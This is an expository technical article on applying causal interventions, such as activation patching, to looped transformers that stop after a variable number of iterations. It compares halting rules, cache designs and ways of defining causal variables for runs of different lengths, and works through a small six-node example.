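# Causal analysis of neural networks whose number of iterations depends on the input

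## Why a variable number of iterations is a problem for causal analysis

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass, the computation of one output from one input. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, sends its input once through a stack of different layers. In some looped transformers, the number of repetitions depends on the input.

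Causal analysis of a network means changing some quantity inside it while it runs and observing the effect on the output. Researchers use it to test whether a trained network carries out a particular algorithm. The standard definitions are written for networks that have the same internal quantities on every input. A network with a variable number of iterations has more internal quantities on some inputs than on others, which affects almost every step of the analysis.

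### The loop and its unrolled graph

With N for the number of iterations, the basic design that Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe comes to three equations:

h(0) = P(x)

h(t) = F(h(t−1)), for t = 1, …, N

y = G(h(N))

P turns the input x into a first set of activations, F is the repeated block, and G turns the last activations into the output y. Each application of F is an iteration, and the run length N is the number of iterations. The state h(t) is the set of hidden activations that iteration t passes to the next one. F uses the same weights at every iteration, so only the state changes. In some designs F also receives the input at every iteration, so the next state depends on x as well as on h(t).

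Causal analysis requires unrolling the loop into a graph without loops, where each iteration has its own nodes even though every iteration uses the same weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) builds such a graph for two language models. Ouro applies its 48 layers four times, which gives 192 nodes, one for each time a layer runs. Huginn has two layers that run once at the start, a core of four layers that repeats, and two layers that run once at the end, so sixteen repetitions of the core give 68 nodes.

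Unrolling also matters in practice. Wang and Reid point out that when a standard tool for recording activations is attached to a layer that runs many times, it keeps only the values from the last iteration, without warning.

Huginn's user chooses the number of iterations when running the model. By the same count as above, 8 iterations give a graph of 36 nodes and 32 give one of 132. The choice also affects accuracy. Le and colleagues report that Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was 58.54% at 8 iterations, 64.67% at 16 and 65.21% at 32. But as long as every input gets the same number of iterations, every input has the same graph, and the analyst can treat the network as an ordinary deep network.

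The difficulty starts when the number of iterations depends on the input. Such a network has a halting rule, a part of the computation that determines after each iteration whether to stop. Some systems run the same number of iterations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence, while others set the number separately for each token, so tokens in the same sentence can have graphs of different depths.

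### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory that most of this work relies on. A causal model M has a set of variables V, each with a range of possible values. Each variable X also has a mechanism f_X, a function that computes its value from the other variables:

M = (V, {f_X})

In an unrolled network the variables can be the states, and the mechanism of h(t) is the block F applied to h(t−1).

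A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of X by a fixed value x. Everything that depends on X then has to be recomputed, and everything else stays as it was:

M[X ← x]

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose value comes from another run of the same model. The analyst runs the model on a source input s, notes the value X(s) that the variable takes there, and puts that value into the run on a base input b:

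M(b)[X ← X(s)]

The analyst takes a value from one run, the source run, and inserts it into another, the base run. Transformer researchers mostly call this activation patching.

A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the 4 in the base run, the algorithm should output 9 + 5 = 14. If some group of activations in the network holds the intermediate sum, copying those activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 as well.

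A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when, for all the interventions the two have in common, intervening on the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts. This requires more than giving the same answers, because a network can add several numbers correctly without computing the sum of the first two.

All of this assumes that X refers to the same thing in both runs. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model over "a fixed set of variables", and their interventions change mechanisms but not the set of variables. This assumption causes no problem for a network of fixed depth, because a layer such as layer 12 exists for every input.

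### A walk around six nodes

A small constructed example shows where the assumption fails. Six nodes form a cycle, 1→2→3→4→5→6→1. An input consists of a start node s and a hop count k. The state is a pair (node, hops left), initially (s, k). Each iteration moves one node along the cycle and subtracts one hop. The network stops when no hops are left and outputs the node it has reached. The run length therefore equals k.

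In the base run s = 1 and k = 2. In the source run s = 4 and k = 4.

| After iteration | Base run | Source run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | (1, 2) | (4, 4) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (3, 0), stops, outputs 3 | (6, 2) |
| 3 | does not exist | (1, 1) |
| 4 | does not exist | (2, 0), stops, outputs 2 |

Some interchange interventions on this machine cause no problems. For example, the node after iteration 1 is 2 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Inserting the 5 changes the base state from (2, 1) to (5, 1). One hop remains, so the run still stops after iteration 2, and it outputs 6. This output is informative because neither original run produced it, and it can only come from combining the source's node with the base's remaining hop.

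Trained networks do tasks much like this one. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped transformers that start from an entity in a graph and follow a list of relations from one entity to the next. In one of these networks, the current entity is represented at a fixed position, where the network later gives its answer. They replaced the activations at that position in a run on one input (the base) with those from another input (the source) at the same iteration. The network then applied the base input's next relation to the source input's entity in 100% of the cases they scored at the fifth hop, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, although training had stopped at eleven hops. This is good evidence that the entity is a variable that can be moved between runs. But this network's number of iterations depends on the length of its input, and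 all the inputs in the test had the same length, so the test did not move values between runs with different numbers of iterations.

The six-node machine has a clean "node" variable by construction. Not every network keeps track of its current node in such a convenient form, so we can only hypothesize that a trained network has such a variable. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied a network that applied four layers eight times to follow a permutation for six hops. The experiment replaced the states at two positions, the one where the answer is read out and the first digit of the answer. When the two prompts contained different permutations, the answer that combines both walks reached a share of 0.19 in one trained copy of the network and never rose above 0.06 in the other four.

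### What the standard definitions leave undecided

Suppose the analyst wants to insert the source's state after iteration 3, which is (1, 1), into the base run. The base run stopped after iteration 2, so it has no h(3) to replace, even though the expression M(b)[h(3) ← h(3)(s)] looks well formed. The reverse intervention has the same problem, because the base run has no h(3) to insert into the source run.

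One repair is to give every run the same long list of variables and mark the unused ones with an undefined value, ⊥. Geiger and colleagues do this with infinitely many variables in a causal model of bubble sort, a procedure that passes over a list repeatedly until it is in order. The theory can therefore accommodate runs of different lengths, but it does not settle what should happen in the network when an intervention replaces ⊥ with a real value, or a real value with ⊥. If a state is inserted after the end of the base run, for example, the state might have no effect, or the run might resume from it.

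Another fix would be to switch off the halting rule and run every input for the maximum number of iterations. Whether this is harmless depends on the network. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies models trained to follow eight steps along a graph, and their answers settled and then did not change with further iterations. The six-node machine would go past its answer, because a third iteration takes the base run to node 4 with −1 hops left. Liang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which too many iterations changed predictions that had been correct. For networks like these, forcing every run to the maximum length creates a different computation from the one the analyst set out to explain.

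Intervening on "hops left" causes a different problem. After iteration 1, the base run has one hop left and the source run has three. Inserting the three changes the base state from (2, 1) to (2, 3). The run then goes through (3, 2) and (4, 1) to (5, 0), so it outputs 5 after four iterations instead of two. The intervention has added two states to the base run. The reverse swap removes two states from the source run, which now has one hop left instead of three, goes from (5, 1) to (6, 0) and ends after its second iteration. In an ordinary causal model, an intervention can change the value of every later variable but not which variables exist.

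The analyst could instead keep the altered base run at its original length. The run would then stop at (3, 2) and output 3, the same output as before the intervention. So the intervention has a large effect if the run's length can change, and none if the length is fixed. An analyst who fixed the length without noticing would conclude that "hops left" plays no part in the computation, even though it determines how far the walk goes.

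Even if an intervention doesn't change the run length, the analyst has to decide which iteration of the source run corresponds to the chosen iteration of the base run. Suppose the analyst replaces the node in the base run after iteration 1. Matching the runs by iterations completed gives the source's iteration 1, where the node is 5. Matching them by the fraction completed gives iteration 2, at node 6, because both runs are then halfway through. Matching them by hops remaining gives iteration 3, at node 1, because both runs then have one hop left. One more hop follows in each case, so the outputs are 6, 1 and 2. All three are correct interchange interventions on the machine, but a proposed algorithm that uses one pairing will seem to fail against a network that the experimenter has patched with another.

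Counting iterations from the start has a clear meaning for the six-node machine, because every iteration makes one hop, but trained networks may be less regular. Liang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in the task from the number of iterations because the two can differ, and their notation for a patch has separate indices for the receiving and supplying iterations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* includes a model that had eight iterations for its eight steps. Its predictions, read out after each iteration, advanced mainly one node at a time along one trajectory and mainly two at a time along another. Iteration 3 of one run may therefore have advanced as far as iteration 6 of another.

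Software can also determine which iterations are matched without anyone choosing. A recorder that keeps only the last iteration would store (3, 0) from the base run and (2, 0) from the source run, and so match iteration 2 with iteration 4.

These decisions depend on one another, so the analyst makes them in order. The analyst starts with the halting rule, because it determines how an intervention affects the stopping point. The next step is to choose the variables, including what represents iterations that a run never reaches. The analyst then decides whether an intervention may change the run length, and whether it acts at one iteration or several. After that, the analyst chooses a rule for iteration matching, which determines which iteration of one run corresponds to which iteration of another. It makes sense to test a proposed algorithm against the network only after these choices are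 made. The last step is to check that the result does not come from one of them.

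## How the network decides to stop

To include a halting rule in a causal model, the analyst has to write it as variables with mechanisms, as with the states. Most rules have three parts: a score that the network computes after each iteration, a mechanism that turns the scores into a decision to stop or continue, and an output rule that determines which states the answer comes from. Networks that compute the same score can differ in the other two parts, which gives them different causal graphs.

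### Adaptive Computation Time

Many later halting rules build on a design for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let such a network update its state several times before it moved on to the next element. An extra output, the halting unit, computes a score from each state:

a(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

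The network learns w and b, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first iteration where the scores add up to at least 1 − ε:

N = min{n : a(1) + … + a(n) ≥ 1 − ε}

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it every element would need at least two iterations, because a single score never quite reaches 1.

The scores also serve as weights. Each iteration before the last has its own score as its weight, and the last has the remainder R, which brings the total to 1:

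R = 1 − (a(1) + … + a(N−1))

p(t) = a(t) for t < N, and p(N) = R

y = p(1)·y(1) + … + p(N)·y(N)

Here y(t) is the output the network would give from h(t) alone. The network averages its states with the same weights and carries the average over to the next element.

Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their running total is 0.3, then 0.7, then 1.2, so the network stops after three iterations. The remainder is 0.3 and the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the outputs of the three iterations are 10, 20 and 30, the network outputs 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. Changing only the first score, to 0.6, alters the weights and removes an iteration. The total now reaches 1.0 after two iterations, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 6 + 8 = 14.

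Most of that change comes from the weights. As the first score rises from 0.3 to 0.59, the weight of the third iteration shrinks to 0.01. At 0.59 the iteration disappears, which changes the output by only 0.1.

Unlike the earlier scores, the last score only determines whether the network stops. It was 0.5 in the original run, but any value of 0.29 or more would have given the same result, because the last weight depends only on the earlier scores. Below 0.29, the network would have run a fourth iteration.

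To keep runs short, Graves multiplied a ponder cost of N + R for each element by a penalty τ and added the result to the training loss. In the example, N + R falls from 3.3 to 2.4. The results depended heavily on τ. In the parity task, the network had to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. It got almost 40% of cases wrong without the halting mechanism, but the average error was below 5% with the mechanism and a τ of 0.03 or less. At low penalties, trained copies of the network solved the task with widely different numbers of iterations, so the run length of one copy is weak evidence of how many steps a task requires.

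The weight p(t) also does not measure how much iteration t matters. Graves describes a variant that penalized the expected number of iterations instead of the total. The networks learned to put most of the weight on the first iteration but continue to a later one, where they produced state and output vectors large enough to dominate the weighted average.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the score a different meaning. Their λ(t) is the probability of stopping after iteration t if the network has not stopped earlier. The probability of stopping at exactly t is then

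p(t) = λ(t) · (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(t−1))

If λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 1, then p is 0.2, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. The expected number of iterations is 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

After each iteration, the trained network stops with probability λ(t). It returns the output of the iteration where it stops. For example, if three iterations output 10, 20 and 30, and the network stops at them in 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 of runs respectively, each run returns one of those three outputs and never their weighted average, 22.

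During training, the network computes many iterations and counts the loss of each one in proportion to p(t):

L = Σ p(t) · loss(y(t)) + β · KL(p ‖ p_G)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The prior p_G is a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same after every iteration, but cut off at a maximum number of iterations. It pulls the network towards a chosen average number of iterations, and β sets the strength of this pull.

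The prior does not always determine how many iterations the network uses. On parity, with a prior that averaged ten iterations, the network settled at roughly three. Banino and colleagues also trained it on lists with up to 48 nonzero numbers and tested it on lists with 49 to 96. It used about five iterations on the test lists and was almost always right, while Adaptive Computation Time stayed at chance.

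### The exit rules of Ouro and Huginn

Ouro, one of the two looped language models unrolled earlier, has a learned gate of the PonderNet kind, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe. After each of at most four iterations, the gate computes λ(t) from the state. But Ouro does not draw at random. It stops when the cumulative probability of having stopped reaches a threshold q:

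C(t) = 1 − (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(t)), with C(4) = 1

N = min{t : C(t) ≥ q}

The user can change q without retraining the model. With the λ values from the example above and a maximum of three iterations, C is 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after iterations 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.5 stops the run after iteration 2, with output 20, and a threshold of 0.9 stops it after iteration 3, with output 30. The expected length of 2.2 does not affect the decision. The gate's score at the maximum length does not affect it either, because the run ends there regardless of the score.

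Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the language model and rewarded it for spreading its probability over several iterations. Without that reward, later iterations would get more probability, and so more training, until the last one had all the probability. In the second stage, they froze the language model and trained the gate to continue when the latest iteration had lowered the loss by more than about 0.005. The gate's score is therefore roughly an estimate of whether iterating is still lowering the loss.

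A model's released code may not follow its published stopping rule. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) read Ouro's released code and found that it never stops early. It runs all four iterations for every token, then uses the gate to select which state to read the prediction from. Every input therefore has the same variables, and changing the gate changes which state supplies the prediction but not which states exist.

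Huginn has no trained gate. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's next-token predictions after successive iterations, and stops iterating on a token once the KL divergence between two successive predictions falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. The rule needs a prediction after every iteration, so these predictions belong in the causal graph too. It tests only whether the prediction has settled, so the model can stop on a wrong prediction.

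Geiping and colleagues applied the rule to the first 50 questions in several subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and had the model answer in free text. The model ran an average of 3.5 more iterations per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56.

Serving software can also change a stopping rule. The system in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) requires each stopping decision one iteration in advance. The score after iteration t therefore determines whether iteration t + 2 takes place, and no token can stop after its first iteration. Accuracy did not fall, but the edge from the score to the stopping point moved by one iteration.

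### What each rule does to the causal graph

The differences between the graphs follow directly from the equations.

| Rule | What the decision after iteration t depends on | States with a direct edge to the output | Random variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Computation Time | All scores up to t | All | None |
| PonderNet when it runs | λ(t) and a random draw | Only the last | One draw per iteration |
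| Ouro's threshold | All λ up to t | Only the last | None |
| Huginn's threshold | The predictions after t and t − 1 | Only the last | The initial state |

A direct edge means that a state affects the output even with the other variables held fixed. In the example for Adaptive Computation Time, changing the first iteration's output from 10 to 20, with the later states and all the scores held fixed, raises the final output from 20 to 23. With a threshold exit after iteration 3, the same change has no effect, because the first state can affect the output only through later states or the decision to stop.

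Adaptive Computation Time and Ouro's rule also keep a running total of past scores, which is not part of the state h(t), so each iteration passes both the state and the total to the next. If an analyst replaces h(t) with the state from another run but leaves the total unchanged, the stopping decision will depend on the histories of both runs.

Threshold exits also respond abruptly. In the example with q = 0.5, raising λ(1) from 0.2 to 0.49 doesn't change the output, because the run still ends after iteration 2. At 0.5, the run ends after iteration 1 and the output drops from 20 to 10. An analyst who made only small changes to the gate could wrongly conclude that the gate has no effect.

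Random stopping creates a different difficulty, because a comparison between a normal run and an altered one mixes the effect of the intervention with chance. If PonderNet's probabilities of stopping at each of three steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, two runs on the same input have different lengths 64% of the time. The analyst can remove this source of variation by drawing a random number U(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, stopping the network if U(t) < λ(t), and using the same values of U in both runs. Huginn's random initial state should also be the same in both runs, although Geiping and colleagues found that the model's states follow similar paths from different starting points.

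A network trained with one output rule may not work with another. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with at most eight iterations. Some of the models learned to predict from a weighted average of their states, as in Adaptive Computation Time. When these models ran all eight iterations but predicted from the last state alone, their loss rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte, nearly as much as the 0.24 gap between the smallest and largest models in the study. In these models, no single state holds the answer in a form that the output layers can use. Models trained with PonderNet's loss, which scores every iteration separately, had no increase in loss in the same test.

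### When each token stops on its own

Ouro and Huginn can stop at a different iteration for each token. This complicates the graph because each token's computation depends on earlier tokens through the transformer's attention mechanism, which uses cached vectors called keys and values. At iteration 3, a token normally uses the keys and values computed for earlier tokens at their third iteration. If an earlier token stopped after iteration 2, the cache has no third-iteration keys and values for it.

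Suppose token A stops after two iterations and the next token, B, runs for three. In its third iteration, B has no third-iteration keys and values from A to read. Schwethelm and colleagues describe two kinds of cache that solve this. One copies a token's last keys and values into the empty places. The other has a single place per token for each layer, which every iteration overwrites.

| Iteration of B | With copying, B uses A's | With overwriting, B uses A's |
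|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
| 2 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 2 |
| 3 | Iteration 2 (copied) | Iteration 2 |

If A had run for a third iteration, the keys and values that B used from A would have changed only in B's third iteration with copying, but in all three with overwriting. The effect of A's run length on B therefore depends on the cache's design, which a description of the network's layers may not mention.

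In Huginn, a later token uses the keys and values from the deepest iteration available. Geiping and colleagues could do this without retraining because the same weights produce the keys and values at every iteration. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar method in Ouro, keeping only the fourth iteration's keys and values for the tokens that the model generated. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 78.85, against 78.92 with all four iterations' keys and values. Keeping only the first iteration's keys and values reduced the score to 18.73. Sharing the cache across iterations for the prompt's tokens lowered the score by more than ten points. So the edges between tokens that matter may differ between the prompt and the generated text.

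Wu and colleagues used PonderNet's loss to train a gated model with 370 million parameters, and compared it with an ungated model that ran for the same number of iterations. When the keys and values from skipped iterations were left out, the gated model was 0.035 bits per byte worse than the ungated one. When the last available keys and values were used instead, it was 0.020 bits per byte better than the ungated one, although these substitutes differed by 13 to 26% from what the skipped iterations would have produced.

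When several sequences are processed together, a token's computation can also depend on unrelated sequences in the batch. In the batches that Wu and colleagues ran, a token that had reached its stopping point kept running and writing keys and values until the slowest token in the batch was done. Its own prediction still came from the iteration where it reached that point, but later tokens could use its later states, and the number of those states depended on the other sequences. An analyst can avoid this by running one sequence at a time with a stated rule for the cache.

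For questions with a single stopping decision, stopping rules can be compared without stopping the model early. Pagadala ran all four of Ouro's iterations, stored the results and worked out afterwards where each rule would have stopped. On 600 questions and three rules, actually stopping the model early gave the same stopping point and answer in all 1,800 cases. This works because no iteration depends on later ones. In generated text, stopping early can change the cache and therefore the tokens that follow, so the method is no longer exact.

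### How much run length varies

If almost every input used the same number of iterations, the analyst could set the others aside. Pagadala measured how often the number differs between questions in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, using the gate to make one decision per question, with thresholds chosen to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point.

| Test | Stopped after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
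|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 26 | 1,579 | 1,395 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 1 | 643 | 356 |
| HellaSwag (limit of 3) | 0 | 36 | 714 | 0 |

Run lengths differ in about half of random base-source pairs from OpenBookQA, nearly always by one iteration. On HellaSwag, most pairs have the same run length.

The spread depends on the threshold and the task. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested two sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks, and the gate's average stopping point ranged from 2.49 to 3.94 iterations out of four. In the looped model AdaPonderLM (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), early stopping saved about a tenth of the computation. It has a separate gate for each iteration because a shared one made training unstable, so its halting mechanism changes between iterations even though the repeated block does not.

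A gate's probabilities can be a poor guide to run length. In the models of Wu and colleagues that learned to predict from an average of their states, the gates gave an expected length of fewer than four iterations out of eight. But when the models stopped at a cumulative probability of 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations on average, because a threshold depends on the tail of the distribution. A token with 18% of its probability on the eighth iteration cannot reach 90% any earlier, however low its expected length is. Analysts should therefore record the number of iterations that actually ran.

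### Whether learned gates beat a fixed depth

If a gate identifies the inputs that need more work, it should do better than giving every input the same number of iterations. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro's gate on MMLU, and it beat a fixed number of iterations at every average they tried. The model reached 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 iterations, against about 67% when it always ran four. But a simple rule that stops once the state barely changes came within one or two points of the gate's accuracy when the average number of iterations was moderate.

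In Pagadala's comparison, the gate also saved more iterations than a fixed depth within the same accuracy limit. It saved 13.6% on OpenBookQA, 16.1% on CommonsenseQA and 26.2% on HellaSwag, while a fixed depth saved none on the first two and 25% on HellaSwag.

How the gate compared with other adaptive rules depended on how Pagadala chose the thresholds. When the thresholds had to pass a strict statistical check, a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would still change saved 5.3 percentage points more than the gate. With a looser check, the classifier saved 2.2 points less than the gate, although most of the thresholds chosen that way violated the accuracy limit on new questions. The classifier was not demonstrably better than an untrained rule like Huginn's.

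Popescu and colleagues looked for the source of the gates' weaknesses by studying small networks that solve arithmetic problems in at most six iterations. Some networks had a learned gate. Others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on each iteration's loss. They stopped when their best answer was far enough ahead of the second best. When the weights favoured early iterations, these networks reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.38 iterations. Networks with a simple gate and the same preference for early iterations needed 2.80, more than the 2.50 that the networks without a gate needed at a fixed depth.

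The cause seems to lie more in the states than in the gate. When Popescu and colleagues froze a network trained without a gate and fitted a new gate to it, the gate worked well. When they did the same with a network trained jointly with a gate, the new gate was no better than the old one. In joint training, the gate's probabilities determine how much each iteration's loss counts, so the gate shapes the states it later selects from. A causal analysis of the finished network cannot detect this influence, because changing the gate after training does not change the weights of the repeated block.

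In the most demanding comparison, Wu and colleagues found that models trained with PonderNet's loss stopped early only under a strong prior that favored doing so. With this prior, the models ran for about three iterations and were about 0.02 bits per byte better than a model without a gate that ran for the same number. Most of that advantage disappeared when 32 sequences ran together, because each batch had to run until its last token stopped. The gated models also did not outperform a model trained from the start to run about three iterations. The delay in batches is partly an engineering problem. The system of Schwethelm and colleagues fills the places of stopped tokens with new ones, and it generated text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as Ouro at full depth.

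To test whether the gate gave extra iterations to the right tokens, Wu and colleagues took the run lengths it had chosen and shuffled them among the tokens. The loss of the smallest model rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte, which removed about two fifths of its lead. The gate's choices therefore carry information about which tokens need more iterations, but the effect on this model is small. In the six-node machine, by contrast, giving a run another input's length would usually produce a wrong answer.

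## Choosing the variables when runs differ in length

The halting rule determines how many states a run has, but a causal model needs the same set of variables for every run. The analyst must therefore decide what the model contains for iterations that a run never reaches. This choice does not affect the outputs of ordinary runs, but it can change the model's predictions after an intervention.

The six-node machine is simple enough to write out under each construction. Let v(t) be the node after iteration t and r(t) the number of hops left, so the state h(t) is the pair (v(t), r(t)). The machine stops at the first iteration where r(t) is exactly 0. As before, the base run goes from node 1 to node 3 in two hops, and the source run goes from node 4 to node 2 in four.

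### Padding every run to the same length

The simplest construction sets a maximum number of iterations and gives every run a state variable for each iteration up to that maximum. If a run stops early, the variables after its last iteration still need values.

In the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer described in *Universal Transformers* (2018), the number of iterations can differ between positions in the sequence. When a position stops, the network copies its state to each later iteration until all positions have stopped or the network reaches its maximum number of iterations. Every position therefore has a state at every iteration the network runs, and positions that are still running can read the states of those that have stopped.

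With a cap of 4, the copying version of the six-node machine is

h(t) = F(h(t−1)) if r(t−1) ≠ 0, and h(t) = h(t−1) if r(t−1) = 0

y = v(4)

where F makes one hop. The analyst can instead fill the unused places with the undefined value ⊥:

h(t) = F(h(t−1)) if r(t−1) is a number other than 0, and h(t) = ⊥ otherwise

N = the first t with r(t) = 0

y = v(N)

Another possibility is to keep applying F after the stopping point and still take the output from iteration N. Ouro's released code works like this, since it runs all four iterations and then selects one. In the base run, the three versions have these states:

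| After iteration | Copying | Undefined value | Running on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | ⊥ | (4, −1) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | ⊥ | (5, −2) |
| Output | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The outputs agree for every input with at most four hops, so no test without an intervention can distinguish the versions. Suppose the analyst sets the node after iteration 3 to 1. Under copying, the state after iteration 3 becomes (1, 0), the machine copies it to iteration 4, and the output changes from 3 to 1. With ⊥, the first iteration with no hops left is still iteration 2, so the output stays at 3.

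The right choice of variables depends on what the network does when it stops early. Suppose a run stops after iteration 2 of a possible 3. Some networks copy the stopped state forward and read the answer from the last position, so changing the copy changes the answer. Others exit after iteration 2 and have no third state to change. An analyst who pads the states of such a network with copies, perhaps to get arrays of equal length, adds a causal path that the network does not have.

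How the output is computed matters as much as the filler. If y were the last defined node instead of v(N), setting v(3) to 1 would change the output to 1 in the ⊥ version too. A description of the padding is therefore incomplete without the rule for computing the output.

Using ⊥ also makes it harder to intervene on part of a state. Setting v(3) to 1 in the base run leaves r(3) undefined, so the state is (1, ⊥). This works in the six-node machine, but in a trained network the node may be part of an activation vector. If the network never computed that vector, the analyst cannot replace only part of it and has to supply the whole state.

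The versions also differ when the analyst holds some variables fixed to measure a direct effect. For example, to find out how much of the hop count's effect bypasses the nodes, the analyst might set r(1) to 3 and recompute the later hop counts, but hold the nodes at their values from the untouched run.

| Intervention on the base run | Copying | Undefined value | Running on |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(3) ← 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
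| r(1) ← 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| r(1) ← 3, with the nodes held fixed | 3 | ⊥ | 5 |

The total effect is the same in all three versions, a change in the output from 3 to 5. Under copying, none of this effect is direct, because the hop count affects the output only by changing the nodes. In the version that keeps running, all of it is direct, because the hop count only selects which node becomes the output. With ⊥, the model reads the answer from iteration 4, where the value is undefined. An analyst who reports a direct effect of the halting rule should therefore also report how the model fills unused iterations.

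Padding's main advantage is that it gives an ordinary causal model with finitely many variables, to which the standard definitions apply unchanged. Its main drawback is that a cap high enough for every input may still be too low for an altered run, which can be longer than any untouched run. For example, setting r(2) to 3 in the base run takes the machine through (4, 2) to (5, 1) at iteration 4. The copying version then outputs 5 with one hop left, although the machine without a cap would finish at node 6. If inputs have at most four hops and the analyst inserts hop counts of at most 4 at iterations up to 4, a cap of 8 is enough.

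If a network has its own maximum number of iterations, that limit is part of its mechanism, so the causal model should include it. Any other limit is the analyst's choice, and raising it should not change the results. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, describe a similar problem for systems that change continuously. A modeller who divides time into steps has to choose the step size, then check that the results do not depend on it.

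### Infinitely many variables

The analyst can avoid an arbitrary cap by including v(t) and r(t) for every t. Geiger and colleagues' model of bubble sort takes this approach. But an infinite set of equations may not have a unique solution, even without a cycle. Peters and Halpern give the example of variables that can be 0 or 1, with

X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, X₃ = X₄, …

Setting all the variables to 0 solves these equations, and so does setting them all to 1. Each variable depends on the next, so the chain never reaches a starting point. An unrolled loop doesn't have this problem, because h(t) depends on h(t−1) and the chain reaches the input after t steps.

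Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, define a structural equation model with infinitely many variables and a starting time. Each variable X has a mechanism f_X and is assigned a time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A mechanism can depend only on variables with an earlier time, so the values are determined in order from time 0 and the solution is unique. Interventions work as they do in a finite model.

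Ibeling and Icard wanted to reason about an unknown number of objects, such as the aircraft behind a set of radar blips. One of their variables could be the position of the 77th aircraft, which takes the special value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft. Similarly, a variable for the 77th iteration of a loop can be "undefined" in runs that stop before then.

In the six-node machine, v(t) and r(t) can be indexed by time t. The nodes of the base run are then 1, 2, 3, ⊥, ⊥ and so on, and those of the source run are 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, ⊥ and so on. Setting r(2) to 3 in the base run now leads to node 6, because nothing cuts the run off. Even a run that never stops has a solution. If the analyst sets r(1) to −1, the hop count never reaches 0 and the machine cycles through the nodes forever, but every v(t) has a definite value.

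The difficulty is the output. For any t, some input makes v(t) the output, so y would need a later time than every v(t), and no finite time is late enough. One repair is to have an answer variable for each iteration:

y(t) = y(t−1) if y(t−1) is already defined

y(t) = v(t) if y(t−1) = ⊥ and r(t) = 0

y(t) = ⊥ otherwise

Each answer y(t) needs a time between those of the states v(t) and v(t+1), so the analyst can give states even times and answers odd ones. In the base run, the answers are ⊥, ⊥, 3, 3, 3 and so on. This version copies the answer forward but not the state, so setting v(3) to 1 leaves the answer at 3. A run that never stops still has a solution, but it never produces an answer.

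Ibeling and Icard also define causal models as programs. Their simulation model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer, with one tape for its working and another with a square for each variable. The program can write to each of these squares only once. Under an intervention, the program behaves as if the chosen square already held the inserted value, and it cannot overwrite that value. For example, if r(1) is set to 3 in the base run, the loop reads the 3 when it checks whether to stop, and continues. Activation patching works in much the same way, by replacing a value before later layers use it.

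A simulation model has a solution only if it eventually gives every variable a value. So after the walk ends, the program for the six-node machine has to keep running forever, writing "undefined" in the remaining squares.

Equations and programs can disagree about interventions, but Ibeling and Icard prove that, under certain conditions, every model of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind with the same solution under every computable intervention. The equations must have a computable time map and computable mechanisms. The program must have a solution under every computable intervention, and a computable time map must order its variables so that each is influenced only by earlier ones. Setting variables to the values they already have must also leave the program's results unchanged. When these conditions hold, the analyst can prove things about the equations and run experiments on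 the code.

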